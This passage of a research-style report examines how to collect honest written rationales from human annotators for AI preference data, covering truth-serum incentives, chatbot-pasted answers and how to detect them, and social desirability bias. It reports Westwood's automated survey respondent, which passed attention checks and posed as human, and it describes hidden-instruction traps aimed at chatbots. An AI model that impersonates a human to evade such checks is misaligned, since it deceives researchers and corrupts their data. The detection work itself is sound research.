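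Asking people to confirm a summary of their answer is risky because they may approve one that is wrong. Barari and colleagues had their chatbot sort answers into categories and ask respondents whether it had understood them correctly. For reasons about the economy, respondents confirmed 96% of the labels, but independent coders who checked a sample agreed with only 67%. Respondents said that no category fit for less than 5% of answers, while coders said so for 10% to 40%, depending on the question. If an AI assistant tidied up an annotator's rationale and asked for approval, the annotator would probably approve it even if the new version gave a different reason.

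Follow-ups can also change the choice itself. Austin and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions later in the survey. People whom an AI had interviewed about their first answers were more likely to have changed them than people who had explained nothing, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. For people asked a fixed "why" question, the increases were 6 and 3 points, though the increase on tariffs could be chance. Answers moved slightly toward the extremes, which is another reason to record the choice before asking follow-ups.

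For most annotation, one neutral follow-up is probably enough. If the annotator writes that the answer "seems dismissive", the follow-up can be "Which words gave you that impression?" This prompts the annotator for the detail a rubric writer needs without suggesting the request for English. The same question can be used every time, so the developer may not need an AI interviewer. An interviewer seems more useful for statements about what an AI should do, because people may need several questions to work out what they think.

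### Speaking instead of typing

Speaking takes less effort than typing, particularly on a phone. In a randomized smartphone survey published in 2022, Konstantin Gavras and colleagues found that spoken answers to political questions were longer than typed ones and differed in content. But some people won't speak into a device. In earlier work, Melanie Revilla and colleagues found that more questions went unanswered when a smartphone survey asked for spoken answers.

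Geiecke and Jaravel compared voice and text in AI interviews. Sociologists read transcripts without being told which method produced them, and graded each interviewer against what an expert could have done in a text chat. The AI scored 3.9 out of 5 by voice and 3.2 by text. Each average rests on fewer than 20 grades, so the difference could be chance. The grades also measure the interviewer's performance, not whether the answers were true or useful. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, concluded that the quality of their follow-up questions was still unclear.

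Voice suits an annotator at home better than one in a shared office, where colleagues would hear every complaint.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

A bonus normally requires a correct answer to compare with, and there isn't one for why a person preferred a reply. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of people will pick each option. The scoring favors answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who picks option $k$ receives:

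$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who picked option $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (an average that multiplies values instead of adding them). The person's own prediction for option $j$ is $y_j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much prediction accuracy counts toward the score. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

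Suppose annotators who rejected the shorter flurk answer choose between two main reasons, its tone and its lack of detail. Tone gets 30% of the votes and detail gets 70%, while the geometric means of their predictions were 20% and 78%, which needn't add up to 100%. Tone was more common than predicted, so anyone who picked it gets log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Anyone who picked detail gets log(0.70/0.78), or about −0.11. If a person who picked tone had predicted 25% and 75%, the second part of the formula would subtract less than 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 1, for a total of about 0.40.

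Annotators can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An annotator who minded the tone will expect that reaction to be more common than an annotator who didn't mind it would, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate it. The honest answer then seems to that annotator the most likely to be surprisingly common.

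The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and expect everyone else to be honest. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per task, which is too few to estimate reliably how common each answer is. The method is also vulnerable to coordination. If everyone picks "clarity" and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. When $\alpha$ is 1, honest answers also average zero, so annotators can agree on an answer without considering the task and not lower their average score.

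Even when it works, the method rewards sincerity, so it can't recover a reason that the annotator doesn't know.

In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested the truth serum and other incentives on MTurk workers answering questions about a website. Workers gave more accurate answers when a payment scheme made them think about how their peers would respond. Most other incentives had weak effects. This is useful evidence of better content, but thinking about other people's answers may have helped more than the payment formula did. With rationales, thinking about other people's answers could also backfire by encouraging annotators to write what they expect others to say.

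### Extending the idea to written reasons

Prelec's method needs a list of options, but a related approach called peer prediction now works with free text. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. It pays people according to how well their report helps predict someone else's report on the same thing. In 2024, Yuxuan Lu and colleagues used a language model to make the predictions, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. One way to write the score for person $i$, using a colleague $j$ who judged the same item, is:

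$$\log p(r_j \mid r_i, s) - \log p(r_j \mid s)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the reasons they wrote, $s$ is background that both could see, and $p$ is the probability the language model assigns to the colleague's text. The second term doesn't depend on what person $i$ wrote, so it only sets the zero point. For annotators, the background would be the prompt and both answers.

Suppose the colleague wrote that the request for English "seems dismissive". If the first annotator's rationale, "asks for English, which is rude", triples the probability the model assigns to that sentence, the first annotator scores log 3, or about 1.10. "Response 2 is better" would barely change the probability, so it would score close to zero. The model needs the two answers as background, because otherwise an annotator could score well just by describing them.

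Lu and colleagues prove that effort and honesty are approximately the best strategy if others are also honest and the model predicts well enough. They tested the scores on existing Yelp reviews and reviews of machine learning papers. The average scores separated human reviews of the papers from ones written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This shows that the scores track quality to some extent, but nobody in the test was writing for money, so it doesn't show that people would write better reasons if their pay depended on the score.

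The method could pay annotators for stock phrases and flattering reasons. If most of them write about "clarity", then mentioning clarity predicts what a colleague will write, so it earns money. If annotators often choose by length but write about respect, an honest "I liked that it was longer" will score worse than another sentence about respect. A valid point that only one person noticed also earns little, and the agreement filter in *RLBFF* would similarly discard it. A developer could use the scores to decide which rationales to read first, but basing pay on them would put the most pressure on annotators whose reasons are unusual.

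## Keeping out answers written by language models

An annotator who chose the longer flurk answer can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask why the longer one is better, and submit the reply as the rationale. In Krosnick's terms this is strong satisficing, because the annotator skips retrieval and judgment. But strong satisficers used to reveal themselves by writing "don't know", an off-topic remark or a typed smiley. A chatbot's reply is long, fluent and on topic, and it can quote the request for English just as a careful annotator would.

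People who use a chatbot can even show more of the usual signs of effort than people who write their own answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded what 250 people in the United States typed, copied and pasted during a survey about drones and privacy. On one open-ended question, the people they suspected of using a chatbot submitted a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for everyone else. The suspected users also spent longer on the survey, about ten minutes instead of six, though that difference could be due to chance. Pasted answers would probably do well on all of Schmidt and colleagues' measures of quality.

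An ordinary comprehension question did better. Only 67% of the suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just seen, compared with 91% of the others. Every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got it right, and they suggest that some people have a chatbot do the writing and click through the rest carelessly. An annotator who did this would submit a careless preference with a well-argued defense, and anyone using the rationale to check the preference would trust that preference too much.

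### How common it is

The 2026 estimates depend heavily on where researchers found their participants. Xu and Malkin, who collected their data in July and August 2025, flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, and 84% of 49 people on MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants, across three studies, submitted text they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter them. The researchers identified these participants by comparing the number of keys people pressed with the length of their answers. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a bonus for quality would have rewarded many of them.

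MTurk and Prolific looked much more alike in 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on MTurk used language models for the task. A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found that about a third did on Prolific. Both studies asked people to summarize scientific abstracts, which is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the lower figures from Prolific since then don't show that workers there have stopped using language models.

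Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and 34% said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. According to the news site TechRound, about a quarter did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. The question covered people's habits, not one particular survey, so 34% is compatible with 9% in any single study.

Software that completes a survey without a person is a separate problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question told humans to type one number and language models another, it gave the human answer every time. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform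 that tracks its members. Their group includes a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company.

Estimates of how common such agents are in online surveys vary. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk, but in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most of the detected agents looked more like scripted bots than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform. Some of those who failed must be people, since 2.4% of humans tested in person also failed, and people at home may pay less attention.

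Some annotators reportedly use chatbots, but there is no reliable estimate of the rate. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for this. Their work was to assess users' prompts and chatbot responses, according to Scottish Legal News' summary of the story, *And finally… slop to it*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that the agencies auditing for such shortcuts manage more than 10,000 contractors. A New Scientist investigation also found many paid AI trainers using chatbots against the rules, according to an Albanian-language article, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026).

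*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers they attributed to language models, and six of those 44 had kept such answers without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.

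### What a borrowed reason does to the data

Chatbot text is more uniform than human text. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models, and the models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly about social groups. Veselovsky and colleagues found the same uniformity in the summaries they collected through Prolific. Summaries that a classifier labeled as machine-written scored 46% on their similarity scale, and the rest scored 27%.

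In the drone survey, suspected chatbot users wrote longer answers and mentioned a median of four themes, while the others mentioned one. Yet only 11% of the suspected users' answers asked for personal data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others' answers. Some of the difference may be between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific.

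For the flurk pair, a chatbot might turn "a little snarky" into a sentence about a respectful and constructive tone, and add something polite about the losing answer. The annotator then appears more courteous and balanced than they are, without having tried to make a good impression. Even a personal story may not come from the annotator's own experience. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) found that AI-assisted answers can read as reflective and emotionally plausible with no real experience behind them, which would be a serious problem for someone drafting a constitution from people's accounts.

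Some methods for using rationales would make this problem worse. If several annotators paste from the same chatbot, their answers will agree, so the chatbot's criteria will pass the agreement filter in *RLBFF* while the filter removes a real complaint that only one person made. A peer-prediction bonus would pay the annotators for agreeing. Training a judge on the resulting checklist would then reward it for detecting what language models already detect.

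Evidence from labeling suggests that this kind of feedback loop is realistic. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made more than 7,000 judgments, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade models, the scores rose sharply because the labels were now closer to the models' answers.

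Nobody seems to have trained a reward model on data with a known share of rationales pasted from a language model. Such rationales might do little damage to ordinary performance, since Just and colleagues improved a chat model with machine-written reasons. But a developer who receives pasted rationales pays the price of human writing for text a model could generate for almost nothing, and doesn't get the information that only the annotator could report.

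### Asking people not to, and making it harder

Veselovsky and colleagues ran the most informative test of prevention. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarizing task. Some workers read a direct request not to use ChatGPT, and others read only a request to use their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and for others the page blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated percentage of chatbot use.

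| Request | No obstacle | Text as image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| "In your own words" | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Direct request | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Directly asking people not to use language models, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut use by a little under half. Asking people to use their own words had almost no effect by itself. The direct request also slightly reduced the share of essential keywords in the summaries that looked human. People may have written worse summaries, or the "human" summaries in the other groups may have included some undetected chatbot text, which kept more keywords.

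When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to agree to answer without AI, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none. A drop this small could easily be chance, but the request is easy to add. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested three commercial browser agents on the survey. Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7, and Gemini never completed any version. Westwood's respondent shows that an agent instructed to pass as human can behave very differently.

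Blocking paste had mixed results on MTurk. Estimated chatbot use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the script. Blocking paste also removes the best evidence of who is using a chatbot.

Blocking paste has another drawback for rationales, because a careful annotator may want to copy "whatever language that is" from the model's answer, and a rubric writer needs exactly that detail. A developer who does block paste should let annotators insert a passage by highlighting it.

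### Records of how the text arrived

Xu and Malkin's main detection rule flags people who copy at least ten words from the survey and paste in at least ten words from elsewhere. Another flags anyone who pastes at least once per open-ended question. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of chatbot use, since 31% of participants did one or the other. The rules miss anyone who sends the chatbot a screenshot and then either retypes the reply or pastes into only a few answers.

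Records of completion time and tab switching are less useful for detecting chatbot use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues they had seen chatbot answers, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign. In the drone survey, however, the suspected users were, if anything, slower. Counting how often people left the survey's browser tab classified 80% of participants correctly, but calling everybody honest would have been right 77% of the time.

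Asking people afterward whether they used a chatbot catches few of those who did. In the nine-version experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it. Xu and Malkin promised their Prolific participants in the survey that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, but none admitted using one.

### Judging the text itself

Two people who read the drone answers missed 11 participants whom the paste records or their own admissions had flagged, and suspected 6 whom that evidence had cleared. Most of those 6 were Prolific users, who may simply have written better. Nobody knows for certain which participants used a language model, so the readers may have been right where they disagreed with the records.

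Automated classifiers have the same difficulty. Veselovsky and colleagues trained one that labeled 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker hadn't. This difference is evidence that the classifier works, but neither figure is an error rate. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from earlier research that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text, on unfamiliar subjects and on text that a person and a model wrote together. A rationale of 10 to 50 words also contains very little text for a detector to analyze.

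Some researchers still screen rationales this way. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by human writers and AI and had to explain their choices. The researchers ran every explanation through Pangram, a commercial detector, and excluded the people it flagged for using AI. If the detector flags someone by mistake, the study loses that person's choices as well as their explanations.

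Comparing one person's answers with each other may be more promising. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) measured whether people gave similar answers to similar questions in a survey on mental health. On a statistical measure of how closely the similarity of answers tracked the similarity of questions, humans scored 0.55 and a language model playing an assigned character scored 0.16, because the model's answers sounded alike whatever the question. An annotator's reasons should also vary with the task. However, a chatbot's reasons would vary too if it saw both of the answers the annotator was judging, and a tired human's might not.

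### Traps, platform checks and supervision

Some researchers hide an instruction in the survey that a chatbot will read but a person won't see. An answer that follows the instruction is fairly convincing evidence that the participant used a chatbot, but the method seems to miss most people who use one. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions, but a hidden request for the word "hazelnut" caught only 1.6% of participants. Hidden text can also wrongly flag a blind annotator whose screen reader speaks it aloud.

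Platforms can watch behavior across many surveys. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that Prolific's own check for automated agents was 100% accurate in internal tests. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check caught all 125 agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 humans. With no errors among 124 people, the true rate of wrongly flagged humans could still be about 2%. Westwood points out that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. The test also doesn't measure how well the check handles the likelier case for annotation, in which a real person logs in, reads the task and pastes in a model's explanation.

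Even a low error rate matters when few people cheat. Suppose a test catches every chatbot user and wrongly flags 2.4% of honest people. If 80 of 1,000 annotators use chatbots, it flags those 80 and about 22 honest people. If only 10 do, it flags those 10 and about 24 honest people, so most of the people flagged are innocent. A flag is a good reason to check more of someone's work, but not to fire them.

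Honest annotators also paste text, for example after drafting in a word processor or looking up a phrase. Those writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected if they use a translator, since pasting from one leaves the same trace as pasting from a chatbot. Poor English can also make a person look like a bot. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. They were answering surveys for money under false pretenses, but an honest annotator could give the same impression.

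Supervised sessions avoid much of this guesswork. One researcher in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey prefers a small in-house group with random checks, and Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. Nobody seems to have tested whether either gives better rationales, and being watched may make people more careful about how they come across. A developer could supervise a small random share of the work and compare it with the rest. If the unsupervised rationales are twice as long and much more alike, chatbot use is a likely reason.

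### Telling help from replacement

Not all chatbot use replaces the annotator's thinking. According to TechRound, the most common reason Prolific users gave for using a chatbot was that it made their thoughts easier to express. Someone with limited English might write "bad tone" without help and "asks the user to switch to English, which sounds dismissive" with a chatbot. If that is what bothered them, the second version records their view more accurately.

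Researchers are divided on whether to allow AI use. Of the 120 who told Velutharambath and colleagues when they would accept it, 22 mentioned editing or grammar and 6 mentioned support for people writing in a second language, while 14 said never. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes help that changes only the wording from help that shapes the answer itself. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's terms, a chatbot can do little harm at the response stage, but respondents should do the retrieval and judgment themselves.

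In practice, it is hard to allow help from a language model while keeping out answers it has written. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning, and respondents in Barari and colleagues' study approved many labels for their answers that independent coders rejected. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that the same model could make students' essays more alike or more varied, depending on its instructions.

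The simplest evidence of who wrote a rationale is a draft. The form could have annotators write rough notes and highlight a passage before it offers a chatbot's help, then save both the notes and the final text. If an annotator wrote "rude, why must speak English" in the notes and the final text also praises the answer's structure, the praise probably came from the chatbot.

A developer can also ask a chatbot to explain the recorded choice and see what the annotator adds. This is Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, with a chatbot as the outsider. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, turned a similar idea into a score for labels. For two annotators choosing between two answers, it comes to:

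$$P(\text{agree on the same pair} \mid Z) - P(\text{agree on different pairs} \mid Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a language model's own choice, and the calculation compares only pairs on which the model chose the same way. Among the pairs where the model prefers Response 2, two annotators who copy it always agree, whether they are looking at the same pair or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If two honest annotators agree on 80% of these pairs and each picks Response 2 in 60% of them, they would agree by chance 52% of the time on different pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), so they score 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28.

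Tests on two sets of subjective labels suggest that this can identify people who copy some tasks outright, but it is less dependable against someone who forms a judgment and then blends it with the model's. For written reasons, a developer could add the chatbot's explanation to the background in Lu and colleagues' peer-prediction formula. An annotator who noticed the snark and had a chatbot fix the grammar would still get credit if the chatbot's explanation missed the snark. But "the code doesn't run" would get no credit, even from an honest annotator, because the chatbot's explanation would include it too. Because the score measures what people add, it is better suited to deciding whether human rationales are worth buying than to accusing anyone of using a chatbot.

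A developer could test whether writing aids preserve people's reasons by randomly assigning second-language annotators to write rationales alone, with grammar correction only, or with a full chatbot. A day later, without help, the annotators would mark the words in each answer that had mattered to them. If grammar correction preserves their reasons, the marks should match the rationales as often in that group as in the group that wrote alone.

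Many annotators would need less help if they could write in their first language. A developer who needs English can translate the reasons afterward and keep the originals, since a translation program may also replace a word meaning "snarky" with a more polite one.

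## Recognizing reasons written to look good

An annotator who writes their own rationale can still give a respectable reason instead of the real one, and there is no record to check it against. Survey researchers can compare what people say about their grades, drug use and voting with records, and the results give a rough idea of how much people misreport.

### How much people misreport when there is a record

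People often deny things that embarrass them. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, cite Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review for the finding that among people whose drug use clinical tests had confirmed, 30% to 70% underreported it. Women also underreport abortions. According to *Detecting underreporters of abortions and miscarriages*, one estimate is that women in a 2002 US survey reported only 47% of their abortions. In another sample, fewer than 75% of the women known to have had an abortion said they had ever had one.

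People are franker when no interviewer is listening. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer a survey through a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice on the phone or a web form, then checked their answers against university records. Graduates reported sensitive facts more often and more accurately on the web than to an interviewer, with the recorded voice in between. Annotators work on a web form, so they have most of that benefit. But Tourangeau and Yan conclude in *Sensitive questions in surveys* that people also edit their answers to avoid repercussions from third parties, and for annotators the client is still one of those third parties.

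The figures for drugs and abortion describe only people with something to hide. Averaged over everyone who answers, the error is usually much smaller. Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question indirectly. Some respondents say how many statements on a short list apply to them, without saying which. Others get the same list plus the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. Blair and colleagues subtracted this estimate from the share who said so when asked directly.

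| Topic | Error the researchers expected | Average difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8 |
| Having voted | Overreporting | +7 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 |
| Support for an authoritarian regime | Overreporting | +14 |
| All topics | Underreporting | −4 |
| All topics | Overreporting | +12 |

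The differences for voting and for both kinds of prejudice could be chance. Blair and colleagues say they were surprised to find so little sign of people hiding prejudice. (They also assume that people answer the list honestly, so the table would understate the bias if some people lie there too.)

These modest averages are compatible with widespread denial. When people underreport something, the bias in the survey's overall percentage is:

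$$\text{bias} = -\pi^* f$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of people the statement is true of, and $f$ is the share of those people who deny it. If 10% of people use a drug and half of those users deny it, the survey's estimate is only five percentage points too low.

The closest case for annotators is chatbot use, because copying and pasting leave traces. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 31 Prolific workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use didn't admit it, so $f$ is about 0.65. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 28% of workers used a chatbot when nothing discouraged them. If the 31 were typical of workers who used one, asking would have given a figure of about 10%. This 18-point error is larger than any average in the table, perhaps because the workers thought an honest answer could cost them money.

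In *Validation what big data reveal about survey misreporting and the real electorate*, Ansolabehere and Hersh checked survey answers against voting records from all fifty US states. They found that the nonvoters who consistently claimed to have voted were politically engaged, so misreporting doesn't necessarily come from carelessness. If annotators are similar, the most misleading rationales may come from experienced people who know what a good reason sounds like, and a filter for sloppy text would miss those rationales.

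### The reader an annotator has in mind

Blair and colleagues argue that people distort a sensitive answer only when four conditions hold: they have an audience in mind, which may be themselves; they think the audience could learn their answer; they believe they know which answer it prefers; and they expect some bad consequence for giving a different one. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007) similarly proposes that answers about racial attitudes are biased only when people strongly want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable.

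A paid annotator usually meets all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions. A reviewer may read the rationale and can probably find out who wrote it. The guidelines define what makes one answer better than another, and the annotator can lose the work after a bad review. The people who wrote statements of principle for PRISM were under less pressure to look good. Researchers would read their statements but hadn't told them which values to prefer, and the worst likely consequence was slight embarrassment.

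By this account, annotators are under more pressure to look good than PRISM participants are. A PRISM participant can look good by showing concern for fairness, while an annotator looks good by sounding like someone who followed the client's rules. An annotator may therefore be trying to impress someone even in a rationale with no moral language.

Nobody seems to have measured this bias in written reasons the way researchers have for drug use or voting. One obstacle is that Blair and colleagues define the bias as a departure from a true answer, and an annotator who chose for no particular reason has no true answer to give. Another is that free text lets people mislead without lying. Someone who used drugs can hide it in a yes-or-no question only by lying, but an annotator who liked the longer flurk answer mainly for its length, and slightly for its politeness, can leave out the length and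 write truthfully about the politeness.

### Reasons that echo the guidelines

In its guidelines for HelpSteer2, Nvidia told annotators to judge answers by instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority. Wang and colleagues used a language model to search the justifications for the qualities on the rating scales and for other factors that earlier research had found to influence people's choices.

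| What the justification discusses | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Style, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Matching the user's writing style or agreeing with the user | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low figures at the bottom to their guidance, which they say got annotators to focus on substance. They may be right, but the figures would be the same if annotators had responded to charm as much as anyone else and not mentioned it in their rationales.

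The annotators' choices are weak evidence that they didn't write down everything that influenced them. They preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favored whichever answer they read last. If the order did influence them, few annotators would have noticed, and none would want to give it to a reviewer as a reason.

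A preference for length is easier to disguise. The guidelines penalized "unnecessary verbosity", but they also counted an incomplete answer as less correct. An annotator who simply likes long answers can therefore call the longer one "more comprehensive" and make a preference the client discourages look like one it rewards.

Most echoing of the guidelines is probably innocent. An annotator who rejected an answer because it was wrong should write "incorrect", whether or not the guidelines use that word.

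An experiment could separate the two kinds of echo. The developer would give half the annotators guidelines that say "complete" and the other half guidelines that say "thorough", with the same definition. If the groups make the same choices but use their own guidelines' word, annotators are putting their reasons in the guidelines' terms, and the wording carries little information. The developer could then change a priority instead of a word, for example by moving clarity above correctness. If annotators' reasons shift toward clarity but their choices don't change, that is much stronger evidence than the change in wording that they are writing for the reviewer.

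### General statements and particular choices

The most suggestive comparison in AI data comes from Bell and colleagues, who counted how often certain themes appeared in the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for actual choices and in PRISM participants' statements about how an AI should behave.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
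| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Fairness, a value people like to be seen holding, was 16 times as common in PRISM as in the reasons people gave for actual choices. Directness, which people are unlikely to boast about, was the only theme more common in the reasons for actual choices. This could mean that people praise fairness in the abstract and then forget about it when they choose.

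Social desirability explains the rest of the table less well. The largest gap in percentage points is for tone, and wanting a chatbot to be polite isn't especially virtuous. Accuracy is about as respectable as fairness, yet the two datasets differ much less on it.

Bell and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Models already behave well in most conversations, so two answers to an ordinary prompt rarely differ in safety or fairness, and annotators have no reason to mention either. Wang and colleagues independently suspect that their annotators' choices of words referred to coherence less than expected because nearly all the answers were coherent. This explanation also accounts for accuracy, since models still make factual mistakes often enough for annotators to notice.

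PRISM participants and HelpSteer2 annotators were also asked different questions, which may be enough to explain why their answers differed. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, asked people to describe the characteristics and personality traits an AI should have, and to name any behavior or content they didn't want to see. Asking about personality is almost asking about tone, and asking about unwanted content brings safety to mind. The HelpSteer2 guidelines did not include tone, safety or fairness among the priorities for annotators.

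The people also differed. PRISM recruited 1,500 participants in 75 countries to say what they wanted from AI, while Scale AI's annotators were doing a job. Because the people, prompts, questions and instructions all differed, the table can't show how much any one of them mattered.

Part of the difference could also come from how Bell and colleagues counted, which was by searching for short lists of keywords. Their list for tone includes "kind", which also matches "what kind of answer". Their lists for ethics and safety miss a PRISM participant's statement asking for no "vile or unethical responses". The broad pattern is probably still real, because mistakes like these would affect both datasets and because Wang and colleagues, who used a language model, also found tone to be rare in HelpSteer2, with friendliness in 1.4% of justifications and politeness in 0.6%.

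Bell and colleagues used only the survey part of PRISM, but the full dataset allows a better test. After the survey, the same participants talked with AI models, scored the answers and wrote feedback. They also rated how much qualities such as safety and factual accuracy mattered, first in general and then for their choices in a particular conversation. Comparing each person's general statement with their own feedback would avoid comparing two different groups of people.

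Participants could talk about anything in some conversations, but had to bring up values or a controversial subject in others. If Bell and colleagues are right, people who had asked for fairness should mention it more in the conversations about values and controversy, where answers are more likely to be unfair. If they rarely mention it even when one answer is plainly biased, social desirability becomes a better explanation. The importance ratings would be weaker evidence than the scores, because they are also self-reports.

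Even a partly insincere statement about safety can be useful. Bell and colleagues point out that the most serious harms are rare in normal use, so even honest annotators will underemphasize them when giving reasons for everyday choices. They therefore build half of their constitution from the PRISM statements. A developer who discounted every reason that sounded virtuous would be left with only reasons about directness and formatting.

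### Principles that almost everyone approves of

Bell and colleagues found their other clue by asking people to rate principles one at a time. Fifty Americans each rated six of 20 principles from 1 to 5 on nine questions, including whether they agreed with the principle, whether it suited AI in general, and whether it was clear and fair. The principles' average scores for personal agreement ranged only from 4.07 to 4.92. Across all nine questions, 18 of the 20 principles averaged above 4, and the lowest averaged 3.77.

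With about 15 people rating each principle, the margin of error on a principle's average across all nine questions was typically around 0.4 points either way. Most differences between principles are therefore too small to interpret. A developer who kept only the principles averaging above 4 would have discarded two.

Almost everyone would agree with most of these principles, whether or not they want to look good. "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user," for example, is hard to oppose. Agreeing is also easiest for a satisficing participant, who can accept each principle without thinking about when it might be a bad idea.

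"Directly answer the user's specific request" scored highest, averaging 4.58 across the nine questions, while the principle about acting "impartially and without bias" came eighteenth with 4.05. The margins of error overlap, and the averages include ratings for clarity and feasibility, which may have lowered the impartiality score. But directness was also ahead on personal agreement alone, 4.70 to 4.37. If social desirability were the main cause of these ratings, the moral principles should have scored highest. Nothing here suggests that people gave principles extra credit for sounding good.

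The ratings also failed to reveal preferences that people had. When Bell and colleagues showed another 51 people two complete lists of ten principles, all 51 preferred one list for their own use, and 41 chose the same one. Accuracy was the most common reason they gave, although the principle about factual information had ranked only tenth when people rated principles one at a time. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Another possibility is that people give up nothing when they rate a principle alone, whereas comparing lists makes them notice what one list lacks.

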